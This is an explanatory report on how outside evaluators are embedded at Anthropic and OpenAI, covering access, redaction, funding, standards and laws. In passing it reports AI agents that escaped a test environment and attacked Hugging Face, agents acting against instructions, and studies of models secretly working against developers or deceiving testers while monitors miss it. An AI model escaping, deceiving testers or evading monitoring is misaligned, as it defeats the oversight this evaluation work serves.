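OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents act against instructions. OpenAI has also agreed to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems.

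Other laboratories' failures make it less likely that OpenAI's culture is the whole explanation, but they do not show that its priorities were right. The delays to Astra and the shelving of its successor are evidence against the claim that OpenAI always puts growth first. But these all came after the July attack, so they are weak evidence about the priorities that led to it. No court has ruled on the allegations.

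Bonta argues that OpenAI knew the danger, relying partly on the company's own warnings, including nearly a decade of statements about AI-powered cyberattacks. He does not accuse it of underestimating its models. A high capability estimate can therefore become evidence against a company whose safeguards do not match it. That gives companies a reason to improve their safeguards, but also to avoid putting alarming estimates in writing.

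The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe only $200,000. Bonta also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost far more. If he succeeds, OpenAI will bear a larger share of the cost when it misses a danger, which will give it a financial reason to restrict its models at a lower probability of danger.

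## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. By mid-November the two companies had arrangements with six organizations, including METR, which works with both. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to what the two men promised. The other evaluators see less or need permission to publish.

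In the disputes over Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, METR relied heavily on information the companies chose to share. An evaluator inside a company may find evidence that nobody thought to share or that someone would have preferred to withhold. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators observing models during training, following decisions about how to build and release them, and talking directly to employees. With this access, they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

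### The fight over editorial control

Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both companies privately asked for much more control than these statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October they wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish.

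The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the two sides had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. A week later, the company announced that METR could publish without its approval. Reuters published its story after this change, so the story can't have caused it, though the agency's questions may have contributed.

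Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, and that with new firms it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they got to know each other. Anthropic thereby conceded much of the account, since new firms are the least able to insist on better terms.

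OpenAI replied that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions. This would be a clear improvement on its earlier contracts, which required written approval before publication. The excerpts printed in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) classified both an evaluator's results and the terms of the contract as OpenAI's confidential information.

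But OpenAI had not followed that practice in a summer pilot. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The nonprofits could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more openness next time.

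Good faith alone won't settle such arguments, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a rival would like to know which behaviour a company rewarded during training, as would a reader trying to judge whether the training taught the model to deceive.

### Anthropic: more freedom for evaluators it knows

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. The lack of access to architecture probably matters little for measuring what a model can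 do, since testers can do that without knowing how it is built. It would matter more if a new design made a model's reasoning harder for people to read.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted content. The headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) says that the company will not be able to silence the evaluators. This is true of their conclusions, but Anthropic can still have some of their evidence redacted.

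Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact and they may object in public.
- The third adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR is in this tier.

Anthropic therefore gives the least freedom to publish to the evaluators who see the fewest secrets, because it doesn't yet know them. That is understandable for a first project, but first-tier evaluators have little protection if they find something embarrassing during it.

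SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights afterwards, so SecureBio is reviewing a company that will decide whether to expand its role.

Accenture, a consulting company, is to test models and their safeguards through its AI business, Faculty, and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Under Anthropic's criteria for independence, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may well meet these criteria. But it earns money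 by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it gains when customers trust the models. This experience can also be an advantage, as Anthropic says, because Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice.

### OpenAI: four assessors with separate jobs

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The four assessors mostly examine alignment, which is whether a model does what its developers intend, and the safeguards meant to catch it when it doesn't. None of them mainly estimates dangerous abilities such as hacking. A disagreement like the one OpenAI might have had over Astra's cyber rating would therefore fall largely outside their work, though their results could still matter to it, because a model that deceives its testers may also hide what it can do.

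Apollo Research will study the broadest question, whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. It will test four claims by OpenAI, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post in his newsletter, thezvi. OpenAI claims that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. If the last claim is false, the second and third would be weaker, because testers who can't detect subversion may wrongly conclude that none occurred.

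METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR will set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will help monitor and debug training runs.

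Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests that its owners value their independence. But this history is unusual for an evaluator, and a firm that might receive another offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the buyer.

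The table compares the arrangements. Dashes mark details that remain unclear.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Staff and duration | Access | Payment and business ties | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Takes no payment, but receives model access and tokens | METR, subject to narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly |
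| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | – | Narrow | – | Anthropic must approve |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | – | Limited so far | Both companies plan to invest; Accenture helps clients adopt AI | Limited rights so far |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved employees | – | Apollo, subject to redactions and limits on using what employees say |
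| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | – | "Deep access" to models and systems | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it | Goodfire will publish some findings |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | – | Versions of the model from that run, with test and monitoring records | Takes no payment, but receives model access and tokens | – |
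| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected tests | Takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results from internal-only models |

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations. METR uses the tokens it gets from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so they have some value to it beyond the evaluations. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to offer all its outside assessors compensation and never to make payment depend on the result. Some assessors declined the compensation.

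Refusing a fee removes only part of the problem, because evaluators still receive privileged access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know this access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### OpenAI's protocols, clause by clause

OpenAI groups its rules for the pilots under six headings, and the assessors' own announcements explain how many of the terms work.

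An embedded evaluator and the developer first have to settle the scope of the assessment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff can ask for more access during the assessment, but that OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Publishing this doesn't entitle Transluce to the material, but it could embarrass OpenAI if a refusal was unreasonable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Apollo's terms let OpenAI withhold information on the grounds that sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property.

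Under the second heading, Transluce's staff will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, using devices that OpenAI provides. In the summer pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers' devices never left the building. Such rules make it harder to steal secrets, but they can also make employees less candid if a colleague is standing nearby.

The third heading, "Oversight and dispute resolution", matters most if an assessor and OpenAI disagree. Under its agreement, Transluce first raises any dispute about access, redactions or other conditions with its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also go directly to the committee.

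The committee is a sensible place to take a dispute because it can delay a release. But its members are still responsible for OpenAI, and Transluce mentions neither an outside arbitrator nor a deadline for decisions. If the committee took a month to decide about access during a six-week pilot, evaluators would have little time left to use it.

OpenAI restricts which employees assessors can talk to and what assessors can do with the answers. It approves a list of employees in advance, though assessors may ask to speak to others. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This rule is awkward for an employee who wants to report a problem quietly, because the conversation can't go far before the company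 knows about it.

Apollo cannot publish information from these discussions unless OpenAI attests to it, by formally stating that it stands behind the information, or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and also protects readers, since one engineer may be mistaken about another team's work. It also gives OpenAI a say over the evidence that is hardest to get elsewhere. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

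The fifth heading covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, during which a person who has finished an assignment may not take certain other work, such as a job with a rival. OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for conflicts of interest and for security and confidentiality problems. Disclosure helps both the company, which will worry most about evaluators' ties to its competitors, and the public, which has more reason to worry about their ties to the company itself. Long cooling-off periods would make staffing harder, because few people can do this work and several of them are needed at more than one laboratory.

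Finally, OpenAI sets rules for publication and "responsible disclosure periods". The phrase comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw gives the owner time to fix it before telling the public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI had already asked in September for time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit immediately, but it is harder to defend for a finding that the company's tests are too weak, particularly if the company plans to release a model during the delay.

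### What would happen to a bad finding

Suppose Transluce examines a model that OpenAI uses only internally and finds deception in 20 of 100 conversations, while OpenAI's own test flagged only two. Over lunch, an approved OpenAI engineer mentions that the team has known about the gap for months.

OpenAI would receive Transluce's report before publication, and the Safety and Security Committee would receive an unredacted version. The committee's access may be the most valuable term in the agreement, because the directors would learn about the 20 conversations even if the public never did, and they could act on the finding before OpenAI released the model.

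The public would not see the figure, because the agreement bans publishing any results from internal-only models. Transluce could publish a similar result only if it also found the problem in a released model. The ban leaves a large gap in public information, since a model can do harm before its release. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment.

If Transluce reproduced the result on a released model, OpenAI could ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, which might include the design of OpenAI's test or the transcripts that showed why the test missed the deception. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may not seek a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, but it may redact the evidence behind a conclusion. A reader could then learn that OpenAI's test was weak without being able to check why.

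The engineer's remark would be harder to use, because under Apollo's terms the assessors would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation or find the same fact in documents. If OpenAI refused to attest, the assessors could report the refusal but not the remark.

Suppose OpenAI wants the figure of 20 removed and Transluce wants to keep it. Transluce has editorial control, and its agreement refers to OpenAI "requesting" redactions, which suggests that Transluce can sometimes refuse. But disputes over redactions go to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. If the committee sided with management, Transluce could still tell readers that restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions.

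METR would be better placed if it had the same finding at Anthropic, because it could publish its conclusion and publicly dispute a redaction. Anthropic could still insist on the redaction if it fell within the agreed categories. SecureBio would need Anthropic's approval to publish anything.

How much could a reader infer from a note saying that restrictions affected the conclusions? As an invented example, suppose that one assessment in ten turns up a serious problem that the public can't see. Suppose that nine in ten of those reports carry such a note, and that four in ten of the others carry it too, because the company was protecting ordinary trade secrets. The chance that a report with a note hides a serious problem is then:

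(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.20

The note doubles the reader's estimate of the chance that something is wrong, from 10% to 20%, but four out of five such notes are harmless. If companies redacted less, a note would be rare when nothing was wrong, so it would be stronger evidence of a problem.

### Does this keep the September promise?

Transluce writes that its access in its own pilot "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Mowshowitz also says that the four agreements do not meet Altman's commitment, and notes that OpenAI's announcement instead cites the White House accord on AI safety, which Altman and other executives signed in September. The accord calls for independent evaluation without saying how it should work, so it is much easier to satisfy. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He still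 welcomes the pilots because OpenAI accepted them voluntarily and he considers the assessors credible.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees "help you find your blind spots". The lack of Slack access is a serious problem for capability disputes, because an assessor who sees test results but not the discussion of them may find an error without learning whether it was deliberate. In the Vietnam case, cables between officials showed why MACV wanted its lower figure, which recounting the enemy would not have revealed.

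Even METR's arrangement at OpenAI falls short of what METR asked for. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, found a footnote in which OpenAI describes the scope as "less expansive" than METR's October proposal. METR had written that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

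In its defence, OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, also says the assessors have deep access to the most sensitive tools and models that matter for key safety claims. The newness of the field is a fair reason to start with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than Anthropic, which also pointed to the lack of standards and still gave METR employee-like access a month earlier.

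Trade secrets justify requiring secure devices, restricting work for rivals and removing training methods from a public report. They are a weaker reason to control which employees an assessor may hear from, since the assessor has already agreed not to publish confidential information. OpenAI might answer that employees who haven't been briefed on the assessment could reveal unrelated plans, and that a leak does damage even if nobody publishes it. That is a reason for some supervision, but an assessor could still report an informal tip to the board committee without first telling management who gave it.

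The assessors had reasons to accept. Transluce gets access to raw model reasoning and internal tests that outsiders have rarely seen. If it had refused, it would have had only the public versions of the models. It calls the pilot a first step and intends to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, although the details are undecided. Access also sometimes grows once evaluators are inside. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first offered two days. After the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, they got six days over three trips and received a more complete set of transcripts on the last one.

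That investigation also shows how such access can make evaluators less independent. METR and Redwood told readers that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also admitted that they did not want to deter companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgment when drafting and redacting. OpenAI did not have to threaten them for this concern to influence the report.

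The researchers also had little time, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a person's. Transluce's team may face the same problem, since it has six weeks from early December and a large number of transcripts to read.

### The first findings, and a new disagreement

METR's first detailed account from inside Anthropic appeared on 5 November. It came from an earlier project, not the embedded team, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stressed, but the access was similarly deep. For about 11 weeks from mid-August, METR studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

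METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and that AI itself was responsible for much of the speedup. On benchmarks, the company seemed to have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. NDTV reports that METR's team had some disagreements and was uncertain about the result. The evidence could often be interpreted in more than one way, and METR writes that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

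On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's report, from August, had put the speed-up at less than double. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It therefore doubted part of Anthropic's conclusion, whereas for Opus 4.6 it had accepted the conclusion and criticised the evidence.

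A doubling since last year does not settle whether *AI* has doubled the pace, which is what Anthropic's threshold asks. Let last year's pace be 1 and this year's 2, and let *b* be the pace Anthropic would have reached this year without significant help from AI. The speed-up from AI is then:

speed-up = 2 / b

If *b* is 1, AI has exactly doubled the pace. If extra computing power and staff alone would have raised *b* to 1.25, the speed-up is 1.6 and Anthropic is below the threshold. But last year's pace already included some help from AI, and without that help *b* might be only 0.9, which would make the speed-up 2.2. Two careful evaluators with the same internal data could therefore disagree about *b*. The dates add uncertainty because METR's data ran to October, while the threshold question concerned models from July.

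Outsiders can't do much to resolve this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's compliance with its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so worsen the risk METR was worried about. He acknowledged that the material was also commercially sensitive.

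The safety argument is plausible, but it aligns so closely with Anthropic's commercial interest that outsiders can't tell which of the two decided any given redaction. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Which estimate would have suited it better is unclear, since investors might welcome faster progress while regulators might not. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a statement from an independent third party for dangerous tests. Such a statement, perhaps from a government institute, could reduce the suspicion here too.

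McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood relative to its policy.

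## Standards and laws for independent evaluation

Anthropic and OpenAI chose which evaluators to give inside access, negotiated the terms and can decline to renew the agreements. Their safety frameworks allow this because Anthropic commits to outside evaluations only "as appropriate" and OpenAI only "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum likewise recommends them "where appropriate". Evaluators, researchers and legislators want to replace some of this discretion with rules.

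Eight organizations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. The forum produced AEF-1, the first standard for outside evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed audits of whole companies, including how they make safety decisions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) presented a design for embedded evaluation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) later presented a plan for licensed private bodies that would check AI systems against set criteria.

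None of these documents binds anyone unless a company and an evaluator write its terms into a contract. Several of their authors work for organizations that would carry out the evaluations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain from a rule that required more evaluations.

### Payment

Under AEF-1, an evaluator's payment must not depend on the result, and the evaluator must disclose any financial dependence on the company. Brundage and colleagues don't think this is enough, because an evaluator may soften a finding to win the next contract. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate bundles of mortgages, and a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could try another.

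A company that wants the public's trust has a reason to avoid an evaluator known for leniency. But outsiders can recognize leniency only if they see enough of the evidence, which the company often controls.

One remedy is to limit the share of income an evaluator may get from any one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15%. An evaluator that worked only for leading AI developers, each paying the same fee, would need ten clients to stay within a 10% limit. With five such clients, it would have to earn at least half its income elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit for AI may have to be higher because so few companies are at the frontier.

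A common fund that selects and pays assessors would remove direct payments from the companies being assessed. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that each leading company contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, close to what large American companies pay their financial auditors. On the article's figures, that was about 0.05% of each company's capital spending.

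Kalkar and colleagues work out such a fund in more detail. Companies would have to pay in advance, and an administrator would pay evaluators for completing stages of the work, such as collecting data or delivering the final assessment. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto.

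Only a law could make companies pay into the fund. Voluntary funding is less secure, even when the donor cannot take it back. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, but the board still needs Meta to add money to the trust.

Brundage and colleagues recommend more research before anyone settles on a way to fund evaluations, because there is little evidence about which alternatives work. They see promise in having insurers pay, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. That would work better for ordinary business losses than for a catastrophe, which could cost far more than any policy would cover.

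### Shares, jobs and other business

AEF-1 also says that people should not evaluate a company if they or their close family hold shares in it. In 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum set further conditions for embedded evaluators, who should keep editorial control, disclose and manage their conflicts of interest, and avoid "significant commercial ties" to the developer. The phrase is open to interpretation, but Accenture's plan to invest at least $1 billion alongside Anthropic would very likely count as such a tie.

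Strict exclusions would shrink an already small pool of experts. Many people who understand these models have worked for AI companies and own shares they can't easily sell because the companies are private. Brundage and colleagues therefore apply the ban on shares only to the lead auditor. Others could take part if they disclosed their holdings, and a recent employee could do a narrow technical job under someone else's direction. A lead auditor might then take responsibility for a subcontractor's work in name only, without supervising it. Requiring the lead to sign the findings could help, and there is some evidence from financial auditing that signatures improve the work.

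Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods and rotating evaluators between assignments, so that evaluators don't grow too close to the staff they assess. But with rotation, each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from the beginning, and the work needs spare people. Keeping six evaluators at each of five companies would take 30 people, or 60 if each spent a year away between one-year postings. That is more than METR's entire staff at the start of 2026. Brundage and colleagues estimate that there are a few hundred specialists worldwide.

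Where embedded evaluators can't be rotated, Charnock and colleagues suggest that non-embedded staff from the same organization review the findings. This preserves the team's knowledge of the company, but the reviewers' organization still wants the company to invite it back.

Kalkar and colleagues would also ban evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They are less sure what to do about shared opinions. Evaluators and developers often know each other socially and think about AI risk in similar ways, which a register of shareholdings would not show.

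### Choosing the evaluator

A company that must pay for an evaluation can influence it by choosing the evaluator. Under the plan from Kalkar and colleagues, evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a written plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee working for the fund would first reject bids that were technically inadequate or insecure, then compare the prices of the rest. The company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of skill, but could not pick a replacement.

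An evaluator assigned in this way could report bad news without losing the client. Companies would worry about showing their secrets to outsiders, so a separate oversight body would check the evaluators' security and could take away their licence if they leaked anything.

Assignment also gives power to whoever controls the committee. Anthropic, which was suing the government when the Commerce Department ordered it to restrict Fable 5, might not consider a federal appointee neutral. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the members of any body that oversees auditors, and choosing many of the members from outside both AI and auditing.

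### Access, and evidence that access cannot supply

AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access" to test whatever the evaluation is about, as well as enough time and computing power. It doesn't define how much is sufficient. A paper by the same lead author as the embedded-assessment design offers a scale. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels:

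| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
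| AL3 | Examine all the internal workings and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also makes leaks more damaging. Even the word probabilities available at AL2 can reveal details of a model's size and design. The time allowed for testing also matters. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

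Apollo Research has proposed giving evaluators access to the training process, the most sensitive area, in stages. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, evaluators would first give the developer tests to run on versions of the model saved during training, and would later inspect the process itself. The tests would run alongside training, so they need not delay a release. They could reveal a worrying tendency that appeared midway through training but was no longer visible in the finished model. In the early stage, however, evaluators would have to trust the developer to run the tests properly.

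Whoever runs the tests has considerable control over the result. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the international network of government institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data, but there is no record of Kenya running the models. Among the African projects, those that designed their own evaluations without controlling the computing power, funding or model access were at most partly independent. This follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes the ability to keep testing without a supplier's approval. But an evaluator can write all the questions and still depend on someone else to get the results.

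A right of access also doesn't guarantee that the evidence exists. When Michigan's auditors examined the software used by the state's unemployment agency, the agency depended on an outside developer for its data and failed to give them credible, complete information in time. A bank or hospital that buys an AI model may be in the same position, so Kalkar and colleagues want to require developers to share information with evaluators of their customers' systems.

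A company may also withhold evidence on purpose. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors can. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a separate finding. The harsher rule suits a company that is hiding a test result, but the milder one is fairer if nobody ran the test, because the missing data is then not evidence of what the model can do.

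Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, ranked by how much confidence each justifies. The lowest describes the best current practice. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they acknowledge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

### Publication

Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but not findings it disliked, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted and its deadlines for carrying them out.

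The verification plan would give the public much less. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, and so would a regulator or court if someone had to correct a problem. Everyone else would get a short statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations, along with combined findings from many evaluations. People with the power to act on the evidence would see it, but a short statement could easily hide a dispute. A reader told only that GPT-5.6 Sol was below a threshold would not learn that estimates of its time horizon were 11, 71 and more than 270 hours.

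Companies can accept more openness than their usual contracts allow. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and could publish without their approval, although it removed some supporting details without marking each omission.

Governments can also be secretive about how they review models. In a coalition letter of 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which federal agencies review advanced models. Outsiders could not read the framework that companies had to work with.

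### Protection from retaliation

An evaluator is usually much smaller than the company it evaluates, and a lawsuit over a damaging report could ruin the evaluator. Both the auditing and the embedded-assessment proposals therefore include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over honest testing within agreed limits. If the promise is part of a contract, an evaluator could ask a court to enforce it.

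Legal protection for evaluators can be too broad. Brundage and colleagues warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would shield licensed evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. The draft, as summarized, would seem to protect careless auditors too.

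Individual evaluators may need protection from their employers, who want to keep the client's business. Charnock and colleagues propose preserving evaluators' right to report serious dangers to the authorities and forbidding both the employer and the client from retaliating.

None of this stops a company from retaliating in the simplest way, by choosing a different evaluator next time. METR and Redwood Research admitted that not wanting to discourage future invitations had influenced their report on the Hugging Face attack. Compulsory evaluation by an assigned evaluator would largely remove this pressure, but a safe harbour would not.

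### What the laws require

The table shows the position in October 2026, the date of the comparison of American laws and bills by Kalkar and colleagues.

| Measure | Status | Who must undergo evaluation | Who may evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In effect; companies choose whether to sign | Signatories, with exceptions | "Adequately qualified independent external evaluators" |
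| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | A competent auditor, financially independent of frontier companies |
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026; designation by 2028 | Nobody | Bodies can seek state approval by showing expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted in September 2026; registration by 2029 | Nobody | AI auditors must register with the state |
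| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced in July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, every six months | Bodies licensed through the Commerce Department |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Six companies, by their own promise | An outside auditor |

A company that signs the EU's code can use its compliance with the code to show that it meets the AI Act's requirements. A signatory that can't find a qualified evaluator may be excused from using one. As of January, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed, according to Brundage and colleagues. The code also calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three phrases to AL1, AL2 and AL3. If they are right, a company could argue that letting evaluators question the model was enough, but the European Commission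 need not accept their interpretation.

Of the enacted American laws in the comparison, only Illinois's requires developers to undergo an outside audit. The auditor must be "financially independent", but the developer hires the auditor, so the term presumably allows a fee. The audit covers compliance with the law's own requirements, chiefly that the developer publish and follow a safety framework. An auditor might therefore confirm that a company followed its procedure without agreeing with the resulting estimate. That difference could matter a lot in a case like Anthropic's staff survey on Opus 4.6, where METR objected to the quality of the evidence.

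California has done nearly the reverse. It will approve evaluators but does not require developers to use them. The two laws could complement each other if Illinois developers hired auditors approved in California, although neither state requires this.

The FRONTIER AI Act would license evaluators and require developers to use them. The Commerce Department, which imposed the controls on Fable 5 and then negotiated their removal, would issue the licences. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which has not yet been introduced, would override some state laws on AI.

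Nobody can enforce the White House Accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Kalkar and colleagues fear that it will weaken independent verification by letting companies use the term on conditions they set themselves. It may still have some effect, since a company that refused to appoint an auditor would break its chief executive's public promise.

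### When auditor and company disagree

The comparison of American laws and bills covers who may evaluate whom and how often. It lists none that set out a procedure for disagreements between evaluators and deployers, though the research proposals go further.

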